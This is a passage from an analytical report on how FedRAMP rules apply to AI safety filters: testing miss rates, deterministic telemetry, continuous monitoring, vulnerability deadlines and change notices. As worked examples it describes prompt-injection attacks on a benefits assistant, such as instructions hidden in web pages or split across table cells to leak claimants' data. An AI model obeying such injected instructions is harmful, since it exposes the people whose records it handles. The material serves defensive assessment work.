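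FedRAMP lets providers use representative samples if they document and explain them, and adds that many automated services don't need to sample. A provider can check the settings on all its servers, for example, but can't test a filter on every possible prompt. Validating a filter always requires a sample, so the provider's explanation of that sample is one of the most useful parts of the evidence.

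Under 20x, the provider must also automate its checks. The methods that FedRAMP requires for each Key Security Indicator, at least two for class C and four for class D, must persistently "verify and validate" it. If a class D provider cited its filter under Reviewing Protections, the indicator that covers "other unwanted activity", its four methods might be:

- comparing the live threshold and weights with the approved ones every hour
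- sending a harmless test prompt that the filter should always block
- disabling the filter in a test copy of the service and confirming that the service refuses prompts
- running a labelled set of prompts and counting misses and false alarms

Only the last of these measures the error rates, and the provider could replace it with another check on the settings. FedRAMP specifies the number of methods but mostly lets the provider decide what they are. The provider must still show that its automation is "accurate and sufficient" to demonstrate appropriate measures, so an assessor could object to four checks that never test the filter's decisions. In October 2026, FedRAMP linked the automation rule to SI-6, the control on verifying that security functions operate correctly, which slightly strengthens that objection.

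FedRAMP has also changed how far back results must go. Its July rules set minimums of six months for class C and 18 months for class D, but a copy with changes up to 31 October omits them. The Security Decision Record rules call for class C providers to supply daily data covering up to a year, where it exists, and leave the class D details to a pilot.

### What counts as deterministic telemetry?

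FedRAMP proposed the term "deterministic telemetry" in early 2026, in a request for comment on machine-readable packages for Rev5. It wanted to replace security narratives, whether written by people or text generators, with data taken directly from systems. It cited a 1990 government review in which reviewers could not tell whether agencies' security plans were real planning tools or "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement". The proposal recommended this data but did not require it. After public comment, FedRAMP decided to "strongly encourage" it for Rev5 classes C and D.

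The Consolidated Rules now define deterministic telemetry as a factual, repeatable record that comes directly from an authoritative source and can describe a system's "state, configuration, or behavior". FedRAMP adds that probabilistic inferences, generative outputs, and predictive assessments "must not be used to generate deterministic telemetry". *Inside FedRAMP's 2026 Preview*, a commentary by the assessment firm Coalfire, also describes the term as separating factual observations from probabilistic or generative outputs.

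FedRAMP's rules on independent assessment and the Security Decision Record do not use the term "deterministic telemetry", so they don't limit a provider to this kind of data. Test results that fall outside the definition may still be acceptable evidence that a filter works, but the provider can't call them deterministic telemetry.

The definition gives no example involving a safety filter. The table applies it to five statements that a provider might make.

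| Provider's statement | Deterministic telemetry? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold was 0.80 at noon on 3 June | Yes | Rule text, which includes configuration |
| Prompt 4,117 was safe, because the filter scored it 0.31 | No | Rule text, which excludes probabilistic inferences |
| The filter scored prompt 4,117 at 0.31 and let it through | Probably | Interpretation: this records the filter's behavior |
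| The filter missed 12 of the 3,000 harmful prompts in a fixed test set | Arguably | Interpretation: this counts recorded decisions against existing labels |
| The filter's miss rate is below 1 percent | No | Interpretation: this is a statistical inference from a sample |

A filter's classification of traffic as safe does not meet the definition because it is a guess about the traffic, even if the score is reproducible.

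The count of errors seems acceptable because people fixed the prompts and labels in advance, the service logged each decision, and anyone with the same files can repeat the count. The best objection rests on the words "used to generate". Every decision in the count began as a probabilistic inference, so a strict assessor could reject the total as well. But that reading would also exclude any log of what a filter did, although the definition expressly includes behavior. If a smoke detector sounded at 2:14, that is a fact about the detector even if there was no fire. The count seems to be the same kind of fact about the filter, provided that nobody presents it as a fact about live traffic.

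The count should also be reproducible. Small rounding differences could move a prompt across the threshold and change 12 misses to 11 or 13. The provider can prevent this by fixing the order of the arithmetic during the test, but then the tested setup differs slightly from the one agencies use. Storing the individual scores would at least show which prompts were close enough to the threshold for rounding to move them across it.

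This reading excludes the claim that the miss rate is below 1 percent, even when the mathematics is sound, because a confidence bound is a probabilistic inference in the ordinary sense. The provider can supply the count, from which the assessor can draw the inference.

### How many prompts are enough?

If each harmful prompt has a probability p of getting past the filter, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1 percent, the chance of no misses in 299 tests is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 percent. Zero misses in 299 tests therefore supports the claim that the miss rate is under 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The number of tests required is

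n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which is close to 3/p for small rates. A limit of 0.1 percent needs 2,995 tests without a miss, about ten times as many.

The "95 percent" describes how reliable the test procedure is. A filter with a miss rate of 1 percent or more would pass this test less than 5 percent of the time. Passing does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that this filter's miss rate is below 1 percent, because that chance also depends on how good filters tend to be.

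Requiring zero misses is hard on good filters. One with a true miss rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, would pass the 299-prompt test only 22 percent of the time. Allowing a few misses in a longer test gives the same protection against bad filters and treats good ones more fairly:

| Misses allowed | Prompts needed to support a rate under 1% | Chance that a filter with a 0.5% miss rate passes |
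|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |

A small test often cannot settle whether a filter meets its promised miss rate. The benefits filter's 30 misses in 200 are consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true miss rate of about 10 to 21 percent. If the provider had promised no more than 18 percent, the measured 15 percent would look like a pass, but the true rate could still be 12 percent, which would meet the promise, or 19 percent, which would not. Since "other than satisfied" covers insufficient information, the sensible reading is that the provider has to bring more evidence.

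The same formula applies to false alarms. Anthropic's test of its nuclear filter produced no false alarms on about 80 benign prompts, which supports only the conclusion that the false alarm rate is below 3.7 percent.

These calculations fail if the provider chooses which results to submit. A filter with a miss rate of exactly 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of getting through a 299-prompt test with no misses. If the provider runs 20 such tests, each with a fresh set of prompts, the chance that at least one shows no misses is about 64 percent. An assessor should therefore ask how many tests the provider ran, and whether its engineers used the test prompts to train the filter or adjust the threshold.

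The prompts also have to be independent. Suppose a tester writes ten attacks and rewords each of them 30 times. If the filter always treats the versions of an attack alike, the 300 prompts amount to only ten tests. Ten tests without a miss support a miss rate below 26 percent, while 300 independent prompts without a miss would support a rate below 1 percent.

### Attackers do not send random samples

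A confidence bound applies to the population from which the test prompts came. If the assessor samples at random from the harmful prompts that an agency's users send, the bound applies to that traffic as long as it stays similar. Few providers can collect such a sample. If 1 prompt in 100,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to check about 30 million prompts to find 299 harmful ones. Testers usually write or generate harmful prompts instead, and the bound then applies to the kinds of prompts they thought of.

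An assessor can manage ordinary differences between users and testers by collecting prompts in more languages, including indirect wording as well as blunt requests, and reporting a miss rate for each group. Attackers are harder to account for because they look for whatever the filter misses. Suppose the true miss rate is 0.5 percent for the population of prompts a tester samples from, and an attacker tries independent prompts from the same population. The attacker has an even chance of success within 139 tries, and can then reuse the prompt that worked. A skilled attacker will probably need fewer tries, because each blocked prompt provides a clue about what to change.

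FedRAMP already requires a more suitable kind of test, though not specifically for AI filters. It requires assessors to cover certain Rev5 controls every year. These include penetration testing for class B, and independent penetration testing and red team exercises, which simulate a real adversary, for classes C and D. An assessor could ask the red team to hide instructions in a web page and try to make the benefits assistant leak an address.

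One successful attack would be strong evidence against the filter, and the provider could reproduce and investigate it. A failure to break in shows only that particular testers, with a certain amount of time and access, did not find a way through. An assessor cannot convert fifty hours without a success into a miss rate, because the attempts were neither random nor independent. A useful report would therefore include the hours spent, the testers' experience, and whether they could see the filter's scores. It would also distinguish attacks that the filter stopped from those that got past it and failed for another reason, such as the assistant lacking permission to open the file.

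### Why most alerts can be false

An assessor who has accurately measured both of a filter's error rates still cannot calculate what share of its alerts are correct without the base rate, which is the share of all prompts that are harmful. Suppose a service receives 10 million prompts, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its filter catches 95 percent of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. It would then flag 95 harmful prompts and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 percent of its alerts would be correct.

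| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Acceptable | About 10,000 | About 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

About 95 of the 10,095 alerts are correct, or less than 1 percent. In general, with detection rate d, false alarm rate f and base rate b:

share of alerts that are correct = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Better detection would barely help, since catching all 100 harmful prompts would add only five correct alerts. For half the alerts to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000.

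On a test set in which half the prompts are harmful, the same filter's alerts would be correct 99.9 percent of the time. A provider could truthfully report that figure, but an agency that expected it in practice would find that a much smaller share of alerts were correct. An assessor can avoid this confusion by reporting the two error rates separately and calculating the number of alerts for several plausible base rates.

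How serious 10,000 false alarms are depends on what happens after an alert. If the service only refuses the prompt and the user rewords it, one refusal per thousand acceptable prompts may be tolerable. If staff must spend two minutes investigating each alert, they will need about 336 hours, or more than eight working weeks for one person. If an alert suspends a user's account, the service will suspend roughly a hundred innocent users for every guilty one, assuming each alert concerns a different user. A second check can considerably increase the share of alerts that are correct. If it kept 95 percent of the correct alerts and only 1 percent of the false ones, about 90 of the remaining 190 alerts would be correct.

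The percentage of harmless prompts among those the filter lets through can be equally misleading. In this example it is 99.99995 percent, which is weak evidence of safety because the figure would have been 99.999 percent without any filter.

### When the grader is also a model

To test an input filter, people can label the prompts in advance and a simple program can count the errors. Testing a whole service is harder, because the model writes new replies in each test and someone has to judge whether each one is harmful. When there are thousands of replies, providers often have another AI model judge them, and that model also makes errors.

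Suppose a grader recognizes 90 percent of harmful replies and wrongly marks 2 percent of harmless ones. If 1 percent of attacks really produce a harmful reply, the grader will mark 0.9 percent of all replies correctly and another 1.98 percent by mistake. The reported rate will be 2.88 percent, nearly three times the true one. If people have measured the grader's error rates, the assessor can correct for them:

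true rate = (reported rate − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02)

The correction gives 1 percent again, but at these low rates it is sensitive to small errors in the grader's estimated false alarm rate. If that rate were 2.5 percent instead of 2, the same reported success rate would imply that only about 0.4 percent of attacks had succeeded.

A grader that misses harmful replies also weakens a test with no recorded failures. With the 90 percent grader, an assessor needs 332 clean results instead of 299 to support a failure rate under 1 percent. This assumes the grader's misses are unrelated to the filter's. If developers trained both on similar examples, both may miss the same disguised replies, and thousands more tests could record no failures. The assessor can check for this by having people read a random sample of the replies the grader passed, along with all those it marked as harmful.

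Using an AI grader also weakens the claim that the results are deterministic telemetry. That claim is reasonable when a program compares logged decisions with labels that people fixed in advance. If a language model decides which replies were harmful, the count includes the kind of output that FedRAMP excludes, however accurate the model is.

Human labels also have limits, because specialists can disagree about what a filter should block. Suppose two specialists review 300 prompts about pathogens for a laboratory's filter. They agree that it should block 270 and disagree about the other 30. The filter lets through 3 of the agreed prompts and 12 of the disputed ones. If the assessor leaves out the disputed prompts, the miss rate is 3 of 270, or 1.1 percent. If the assessor counts them all as harmful, it is 15 of 300, or 5 percent. If the limit is 3 percent, the filter meets it in the first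 case and exceeds it in the second, each at 95 percent confidence. More tests would not resolve this, because the specialists disagree about what the filter is for. The provider and the agency should decide how to treat disputed prompts before the test, and the assessor should report the miss rate both with and without them.

Ordinary labelling mistakes also limit how low a miss rate anyone can demonstrate. In the 2,995-prompt test for a 0.1 percent limit, if 1 percent of the prompts labelled harmful are really acceptable, a perfect filter will let about 30 of them through and appear to fail. Rechecking only the apparent misses favors the filter, because reviewers will correct the mistakes that count against it but not those that count in its favor. A fairer method is to mix the apparent misses with a random selection of the prompts that the filter blocked, and have specialists relabel them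 all without knowing which ones the filter blocked.

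## What must be monitored after authorization, and how often?

A test measures a filter's performance on the day it is run, but an agency may rely on the service for years. NIST's general guidance for that period is Special Publication 800-137 (2011), which defines continuous monitoring as maintaining ongoing awareness of security, vulnerabilities and threats to support decisions about risk. "Continuous" here means often enough to support those decisions, and each organization sets its own frequencies. Tracking a filter's miss rate would fit that definition, but FedRAMP's monitoring was narrower in practice.

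### Monthly scans and a list of open findings

Under the older Rev5 process, a provider scanned its systems every month, sent agencies an updated list of open findings (the plan of action and milestones), and brought in an independent assessor once a year. A vulnerability scanner mostly compares the software on each machine with a public catalogue of known flaws, called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and compares settings with a checklist. It could detect an outdated encryption library on the server running the benefits assistant's injection filter, but not that the filter misses 40 percent of hidden instructions, because that weakness has no CVE number and every setting is correct. An annual assessment might catch the problem if it tested the filter's decisions, but if the filter got worse a month after the assessment, the next one would be eleven months away.

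FedRAMP itself now criticizes this process. Its *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) acknowledges that past guidance "generally focused only on CVE-type vulnerabilities", and Davis Wright Tremaine reports FedRAMP's complaint that continuous monitoring had effectively required only periodic scans. The new rules mostly use the word "persistently", which FedRAMP defines as repeating in frequent cycles, with gaps allowed if they are intentional and documented.

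Better reports from providers will not help much if agencies don't read them. *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration fully implement continuous monitoring of their cloud services.

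### The rules from December 2026

Two sets of rules replace the monthly scans. Vulnerability Detection and Response covers how providers find and fix weaknesses, and FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) covers how they rate and report them. Both apply to Rev5 and 20x and become mandatory on 7 December 2026.

FedRAMP (2026) had planned to require them from June 2027 but brought the date forward after the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June 2026. The directive ranks security fixes by whether a flaw is publicly exposed, whether attackers already exploit it, whether they could automate the attack, and how much damage it would do. FedRAMP judged monthly scanning "insufficient" for this. A provider that misses the December date can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan,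 with notice to all agencies. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification.

The new rules require providers to look for weaknesses by any appropriate means. FedRAMP lists scanning, bug bounties, penetration tests, incident response and automated control testing. An outdated statement in the Security Decision Record and a failure in the detection process both count as vulnerabilities. For example, if a provider's weekly filter test crashes in March and nobody notices until May, the provider has a vulnerability to address even if the filter worked throughout.

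The table gives the longest interval between checks. "Machine-based" resources are hardware, software and anything else that runs on computers, including safety filters.

| What the provider checks | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources likely to drift | 3 months | 1 month | 14 days | 7 days | Should |
| Resources not likely to drift | 6 months | 6 months | 1 month | 1 month | Should |
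| Samples of similar machine-based resources | 14 days | 7 days | 3 days | 1 day | Should |
| Status of machine-based resources, 20x | 1 month | 7 days | 3 days | None stated | Must for B and C |
| Status of machine-based resources, Rev5 | None stated | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | Must for C and D |
| Status of everything else, such as policies and staff | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | Must |

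FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) defines the "must" and "should" in the last column. A "must" is an absolute requirement, and a provider that fails to meet it may face corrective action or lose its certification. A provider may depart from a "should" for a valid reason if it weighs the implications and documents the decision. The intervals for drift, which seem most relevant to a filter, are all "should".

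A class C provider under 20x must verify and validate its machine-based resources every three days, about ten times as often as a class C provider with an identical filter under Rev5. But the rule refers to the "status" of a resource, which a provider could easily take to mean whether the filter is running with its approved settings.

### A filter can get worse without drifting

Suppose attackers find a new way to disguise their injections, and the miss rate of the benefits assistant's injection filter rises from 15 percent in March to 40 percent in June. The filter has not drifted in FedRAMP's sense, because nobody has altered it. A drift check would compare the weights, the threshold and the software with the approved versions, and all of them would match, so even a daily check would not detect the problem.

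A change in the public's prompts does not seem to count as drift, because drift is a departure from an intended and assessed state, and nobody has intended or assessed the state of those prompts. One could argue that it is a change in an "information resource", since FedRAMP takes that term from a statute that includes information itself, and prompts are information, but this seems to stretch the definition.

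A better argument relies on FedRAMP's detection rule rather than the word "drift". The rule includes persistently checking that resources are "operating as intended and documented for FedRAMP Practices". An agency that buys an injection filter intends it to stop injections, so a filter that lets 40 percent of them through is arguably not operating as intended, whatever the cause. FedRAMP's definition of validation, which refers to expected security outcomes, supports this reading.

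The strength of the argument depends on what the provider has documented. If the Security Decision Record says that the filter blocks at least 80 percent of a specified kind of attack, then a filter that misses 40 percent is not operating as documented, and the outdated statement is a vulnerability too. A vaguer statement would protect the provider from this argument, as it does in an assessment. If the provider has not cited the filter under any control or indicator, as will often be the case for a weapons filter, it may have documented nothing to check.

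The rule on responding to vulnerabilities may be a firmer basis for monitoring the injection filter than the rule on detecting them. A language model's tendency to obey hidden instructions is already a vulnerability, which the filter only partially mitigates. Providers must persistently track, evaluate and monitor every vulnerability they have detected, and they can hardly evaluate this one without knowing roughly how often the filter fails. This duty applies even if the provider never promised a particular miss rate. But FedRAMP sets no interval or method for measuring the filter, so a provider could occasionally rerun the same old test and say that it was monitoring the problem.

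Under 20x, a shift might also show up in the daily metrics that FedRAMP requires class C providers to supply for a period of up to a year. The provider must add summaries for the past 30 days and the longer period, and the daily data must include whether each indicator's persistent validation was passing. Since 8 October 2026, class B providers only "should" supply these metrics. An agency could watch the filter's miss rate rise from March to June if that rate is one of the metrics, but a metric that only records whether the filter was running would not show the change.

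### One weakness, from discovery to deadline

Suppose a researcher in the provider's bug bounty program finds that the injection filter misses instructions split across the cells of a table. A web page containing such a table can make the benefits assistant send claimants' details to an attacker in a link. The provider must then assess how exploitable this detected vulnerability is, whether an attacker can reach it from the internet, and how much it could harm agencies.

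Roughly, a vulnerability is "likely exploitable" if a likely attacker can reach it and would probably do harm if they knew about it. Since the definition assumes that knowledge, the filter's overall miss rate hardly matters. A filter that missed one attack in a thousand would still have a likely exploitable vulnerability if the attacker knew which attack it missed. The provider must also assume that attackers can automate the exploit unless it has evidence that they can't.

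The malicious page comes from the public internet, so the weakness appears to be internet-reachable. But a note in FedRAMP's guidance recommends that providers filter or reject dangerous content before the vulnerable component processes it, and says that once this "prevention is in place", the provider should stop treating the vulnerability as internet-reachable. This could cause confusion, because a safety filter does this kind of filtering, and a provider might argue that simply having one entitles it to longer deadlines.

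That would be a generous reading. FedRAMP's examples are database injection and Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used logging program. In both, the aim is to keep the triggering content away from the vulnerable software, and a filter that misses 15 percent of attacks hasn't prevented exploitation. FedRAMP's definition also covers any vulnerability that content from the internet "might" trigger, which includes this one because hidden instructions can still get past the filter. The argument is even weaker when the newly discovered weakness is in the filter itself.

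The provider assigns a Potential Agency Impact N-rating (PAIN) from N0, for almost no chance of an adverse effect, to N5. Exposing an extremely limited amount of data is a "narrow" effect and gets N2. Exposing large amounts or many types of data is "disruptive" and gets N3 if it affects one agency or N4 if it affects more than one. Exposing most of an agency's data is "debilitating" and gets N4 for one agency or N5 for more than one. If the provider doesn't know how much data the attack could expose, it should assume a debilitating effect until it can show otherwise.

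These ratings lead to the following deadlines for a vulnerability that is both internet-reachable and likely exploitable:

| Rating | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 4 days | 2 days | 12 hours |
| N4 | 8 days | 4 days | 2 days |
| N3 | 32 days | 16 days | 8 days |
| N2 | 96 days | 48 days | 24 days |

If the table trick exposes large amounts of data and only one agency uses the assistant, a class C provider has 16 days. If a second agency signs up and is equally exposed, the rating rises to N4 and the deadline falls to 4 days, although neither the filter nor the attack has changed. The period starts when the provider finishes its evaluation, which should take no more than 5 days in class C and 2 days in class D. At N4, the provider therefore has up to 9 days from the researcher's report in class C, or 4 in class D.

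All of these deadlines are worded as "should", and a provider can meet them by reducing the weakness's impact rating without eliminating the weakness itself. Within four days, it could stop the assistant from opening live web pages, reject pages that contain tables, or limit the assistant to one claimant's file at a time. It could also lower the blocking threshold, but that would cause more false alarms and would help only if the disguised instructions score just below the current threshold.

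Class C and D providers should treat the weakness as a FedRAMP reportable incident, even if no data has leaked, until its rating falls to N3 or lower. This is optional for lower classes.

Some companies have complained that they lack the resources to fix exploitable weaknesses within days. Waterman, FedRAMP's director, responded that companies unable to fix dangerous ones quickly should not be allowed to sell to federal agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). A provider can often repair ordinary software by installing a patch that someone else has tested, but retraining a filter to fix one kind of miss can create others, so rushing is risky even for a provider with enough resources. The deadlines partly account for this by allowing the provider to limit what the assistant can do first and retrain the filter later.

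### Why a miss rate becomes an accepted vulnerability

FedRAMP distinguishes mitigation, which reduces the risk from a vulnerability, from remediation, which eliminates it. The provider may be able to remediate the table trick by retraining the filter until it reliably catches split instructions. But current methods can't eliminate the model's underlying tendency to obey instructions in documents, and the retrained filter will still miss other disguises.

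What agencies learn from the provider's reports therefore depends on what the provider counts as one vulnerability. If it records each disguise that gets past the filter separately, its reports will show a series of problems found and fixed, and an agency might think the filter is approaching perfection. If it records "the injection filter misses some attacks" as a single vulnerability, that entry will stay open indefinitely. FedRAMP encourages providers to group vulnerabilities, but its rule is about grouping affected resources, such as 50 servers with the same flaw, and is little help with thousands of possible prompts. The single entry gives agencies a more accurate picture, and a provider could keep it open while still listing urgent bypasses separately.

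A provider must classify a vulnerability as "accepted" if it will not fully mitigate or remediate it within 192 days of evaluating it. It can do so immediately if it doesn't intend to do more. A 15 percent miss rate will usually be accepted. The main alternative is full mitigation, which would require making the impact negligible, since someone will probably find a way past the filter. If the assistant can open only public leaflets and can't send anything out, a missed instruction may achieve almost nothing. The provider could then classify the vulnerability as fully mitigated even though the filter still missed 15 percent of attacks.

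Acceptance also changes what agencies learn. For an ordinary vulnerability, the provider must report how the impact rating has changed, when it expects the next reduction, and whether the work is overdue. For an accepted one, it reports the current rating, whether the vulnerability is exploitable and internet-reachable, and why it accepted the vulnerability. Neither report has to include the filter's miss rate. The provider can add it as supplementary information if it thinks this would help agencies, and it must disclose enough for them to make informed decisions about risk. FedRAMP forbids irresponsible disclosure of details that would help attackers, but an overall miss rate of 15 percent would help them much less than a list of the disguises or languages that the filter handles worst.

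FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) requires an Ongoing Certification Report every three months. The report covers accepted vulnerabilities, major changes, planned changes for the next quarter, new configuration advice, reportable incidents, and which agencies use the service. Agencies must review each report for changes that affect the risk they accepted. Providers must also report their detection and response work at least monthly.

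Agencies that follow FedRAMP's advice on reading these reports could miss a filter getting worse. FedRAMP recommends that agencies generally look only at overdue and accepted vulnerabilities rated above N2, and review the accepted ones only when the provider adds them or when the agency reassesses its own risk. This is sensible for a flaw in an old software library, which stays the same from year to year. But a filter's miss rate can rise from 15 to 40 percent after the agency has read the entry. Unless the provider changes the rating or points out the increase, the entry may look the same in every report.

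Providers must give agencies a way to submit questions about each quarterly report and must share an anonymized summary of the questions and answers, so one benefits office's question about the miss rate could inform every other customer. Class C and D providers must also hold a quarterly meeting for agencies. These duties start later than the vulnerability rules. Providers with existing 20x certifications must comply from 1 January 2027, and those with Rev5 certifications from 2 April 2027, with a grace period to 1 October. In March 2026, FedRAMP's *RFC-0026 Clarifying CA-7 Continuous Monitoring Expectations for Rev5 Providers* also proposed telling assessors to treat gaps in a Rev5 provider's continuous monitoring as high-impact findings.

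### How many prompts does it take to notice a change?

A provider that wants to report a rising miss rate first has to detect it. Suppose a filter's miss rate is 2 percent and the provider wants to know if it doubles to 4 percent. The test should give a false warning no more than about 5 percent of the time when the rate is still 2 percent, and should detect a real rise to 4 percent about 80 percent of the time. With p₀ = 0.02 and p₁ = 0.04, the usual formula for the number of harmful test prompts is

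n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The two constants come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent and 80 percent requirements. The result is about 390 prompts. The filter should miss about 8 of them at a 2 percent miss rate and about 16 at 4 percent. The provider would raise a warning at 13 or more misses. An exact calculation shows that this threshold would give a false warning 5.3 percent of the time and detect the doubling 78 percent of the time, close to the requirements.

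Detecting smaller changes requires much larger tests. Detecting a rise from 2 to 3 percent takes about 1,400 harmful prompts, and a monitoring program that would detect a doubling could easily miss this 50 percent increase. The provider therefore has to decide in advance how large a rise matters, and an agency should ask what it decided.

Testers can write 390 harmful prompts, but finding that many in live traffic is as hard for the provider as it is for an assessor. If 1 prompt in 100,000 is harmful, people would have to read about 39 million live prompts, which would take about 108,000 hours at 10 seconds each. At the benefits office, 2 percent of prompts are harmful, so someone would have to read only about 19,500, or two weeks of traffic.

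The filter's false alarms are easier to monitor because acceptable prompts are plentiful. By the same formula, detecting a rise in the false alarm rate from 1 to 2 percent takes about 790 acceptable prompts, which the benefits assistant receives in less than a day. A provider may therefore notice a rise in false alarms far sooner than a rise in missed attacks.

Repeated testing produces false warnings. A weekly test at the 5 percent level will give an average of 2.6 a year even if the miss rate never changes, and the chance of at least one is 93 percent. If a provider ran the test every three days, to match the interval for class C under 20x, it could expect about six a year. If it tested five languages separately every week, it would need 390 prompts for each and could expect 13 a year. Staff who investigate that many warnings and find nothing may start to ignore them.

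### Fixed tests, live traffic and running totals

These calculations assume that each test uses new prompts. Many providers will prefer to reuse the same prompts, because they only have to label them once. With a fixed test set, an unchanged filter that reads only text will give the same results every week, apart from small rounding differences. The provider will get almost no false warnings, and if even a few decisions change, it will know that something in the system has changed. A fixed test set is therefore good at finding what FedRAMP calls drift. It is poor at finding a performance shift caused by users or attackers, because it doesn't contain the new disguises they use.

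| What has changed | Fixed test set | New test prompts | Sampled live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold or weights | Detects it quickly | Detects it | Detects it slowly |
| The guarded model, if the filter reads its activations | Detects it quickly, if run through the new model | Detects it, if run through the new model | Detects it slowly |
| Attackers' methods | Does not detect it | Detects it if testers know the new method | Detects it if reviewers recognize the attacks |
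| The mix of languages or topics | Detects it only if the provider reweights the results | Detects it if testers follow the new mix | Detects it |

If the provider records results on a fixed test set separately for each language or type of attack, it can recalculate the overall miss rate when the mix of attacks changes. For example, if it estimates that the share of attacks in Spanish has risen from 10 to 40 percent, it can apply the new weights without writing more prompts. New test prompts cover more possibilities, but their results are harder to compare with earlier ones. If the miss rate on new prompts rises, attacks in real use may have become more effective, or the testers may have become better at writing attacks. Running the fixed and new sets side by side helps to distinguish between these explanations.

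Only live traffic shows what people really send, and a provider can read less of it by concentrating on prompts that nearly triggered the filter. In the benefits example, the filter lets through 9,732 prompts in a week, 30 of which it should have blocked. Reviewers who read only the 412 prompts that scored between 0.50 and 0.80, about 4 percent of the total, would find 20 of the 30.

They would not find misses that score very low, which a successful new disguise may well produce. The provider should therefore also read a random sample of the other 9,320 prompts. If it reads one in ten, it can expect to find about 1 of the remaining 10 misses, and must multiply its count by ten to estimate how many there are. Finding none, one or two would give an estimate of 20, 30 or 40 misses in total, a wide range for a single week. Combining several weeks would make the estimate more precise but would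 delay any warning.

Counting alerts instead would require no reading, and it may reveal a change in the filter's miss rate when attacks are common. It is nearly useless when they are rare. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million prompts and 100 harmful ones, the filter produced 95 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. If its miss rate doubled from 5 to 10 percent, it would produce five fewer correct alerts, while the number of false ones would normally vary by about 100 from one period to the next.

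Weekly tests also waste information, because each one starts again from zero. Eleven misses one week and twelve the next would not trigger a warning in either week, although the total would be suspicious. Sequential tests avoid this by carrying evidence forward. A common one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which factories have long used to detect small changes in the rate of defects. For a rise in the miss rate from 2 to 4 percent, the running total S after each new harmful test prompt is

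S = max(0, previous S + x − 0.029)

where x is 1 if the filter missed the prompt and 0 if it blocked it. The constant 0.029 lies between the two miss rates. At 2 percent, the total tends to fall back to zero, and at 4 percent it tends to rise. The provider gets a warning when the total goes above a chosen level.

With 390 new prompts spread over each week and a warning level of 6.7, CUSUM would give about one false warning a year instead of 2.6. It would detect a rise in the miss rate to 4 percent after about 500 prompts on average, or nine days, which is about as long as the weekly test takes. If the miss rate jumped to 15 percent, CUSUM would usually give a warning within a day or so, after about 55 prompts, while the weekly test would not give one until the end of the week.

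Like the weekly test, CUSUM needs a steady supply of new labelled prompts. Reusing the same 390 prompts every week would be pointless, because the filter would miss the same ones each time and the total would repeat the same pattern or build up from old failures. FedRAMP leaves the choice of warning level to the provider. A lower level gives earlier warnings but more false ones, so an agency that wants to know how useful "persistent" monitoring is should ask how long a given rise takes to detect on average, as well as how often the test runs.

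## When does updating a filter count as a significant change?

A provider that finds its filter getting worse will want to change it, perhaps by retraining it or lowering the threshold. Under FedRAMP's older process, the provider needed an agency's permission for any non-routine change likely to affect security. Under the 2026 rules, the provider mostly decides for itself and tells agencies, often afterwards.

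### From permission to notice

FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* describes the older process. To replace the benefits assistant's injection filter, the provider met the agency's authorizing official and supplied an analysis of the likely effect on security. If the two agreed that the change was routine, the provider could go ahead. Otherwise, the provider wrote a change request and brought in an assessor, who wrote a test plan. The official had to approve both before the provider changed the filter. The assessor then tested the new filter, and the official either accepted the result or made the provider fix the problems or restore the old version. A provider with several agency customers could arrange for some of them to vote on its requests.

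FedRAMP began testing an alternative in July 2024 with a pilot called Agile Delivery, according to LexBlog. Two weeks later, the White House memorandum that relaunched FedRAMP called for a way to update services that "does not require advance Government approval". FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* quotes this line as part of its authority. Under this approach, the government would still get the information it needed to trust the service.

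In an April 2025 proposal, FedRAMP called the old process a "devastating bottleneck". It argued that change requests delayed new technology, raised costs, discouraged agencies from sponsoring services and encouraged companies to run separate versions for government. It also argued that the requests made services less secure by holding up improvements, and that no single agency should block improvements to a service that others share.

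Maintaining separate commercial and government versions is a particular problem for safety filters. If a company retrains its commercial filter every week but needs permission to update the government copy, agencies will use an older filter that attackers have had longer to study.

FedRAMP also argued that an agency that authorizes a cloud service has already accepted that the provider will keep improving it. But providers and agencies may disagree about what counts as an improvement. A provider might count a filter as improved if it blocks fewer legitimate questions, even if it misses more attacks. An official who accepted a 15 percent miss rate has not necessarily accepted a 30 percent one.

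FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced in February that the FedRAMP Board had voted to support wide adoption of the new process. According to the announcement, the process "doesn't just open the door for random change". It becomes mandatory for existing certifications on 1 January 2027, but Rev5 providers have a grace period until 1 June, and 20x providers have until their first independent assessment that starts after 1 January. Some Rev5 providers may therefore still need permission to replace a filter.

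### How a provider classifies a change

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out a sequence of questions for class B, C and D providers:

1. Is the change significant, meaning that it is likely to "substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system"? If not, these rules require no notice.
2. Is it likely to change the certification class of the whole service? If so, the provider needs a new assessment.
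3. Does it regularly and routinely recur as part of running the service or fixing vulnerabilities? If so, it is "routine recurring".
4. Does it introduce substantive potential risks that are likely to affect existing decisions about risk? If so, it is "transformative".
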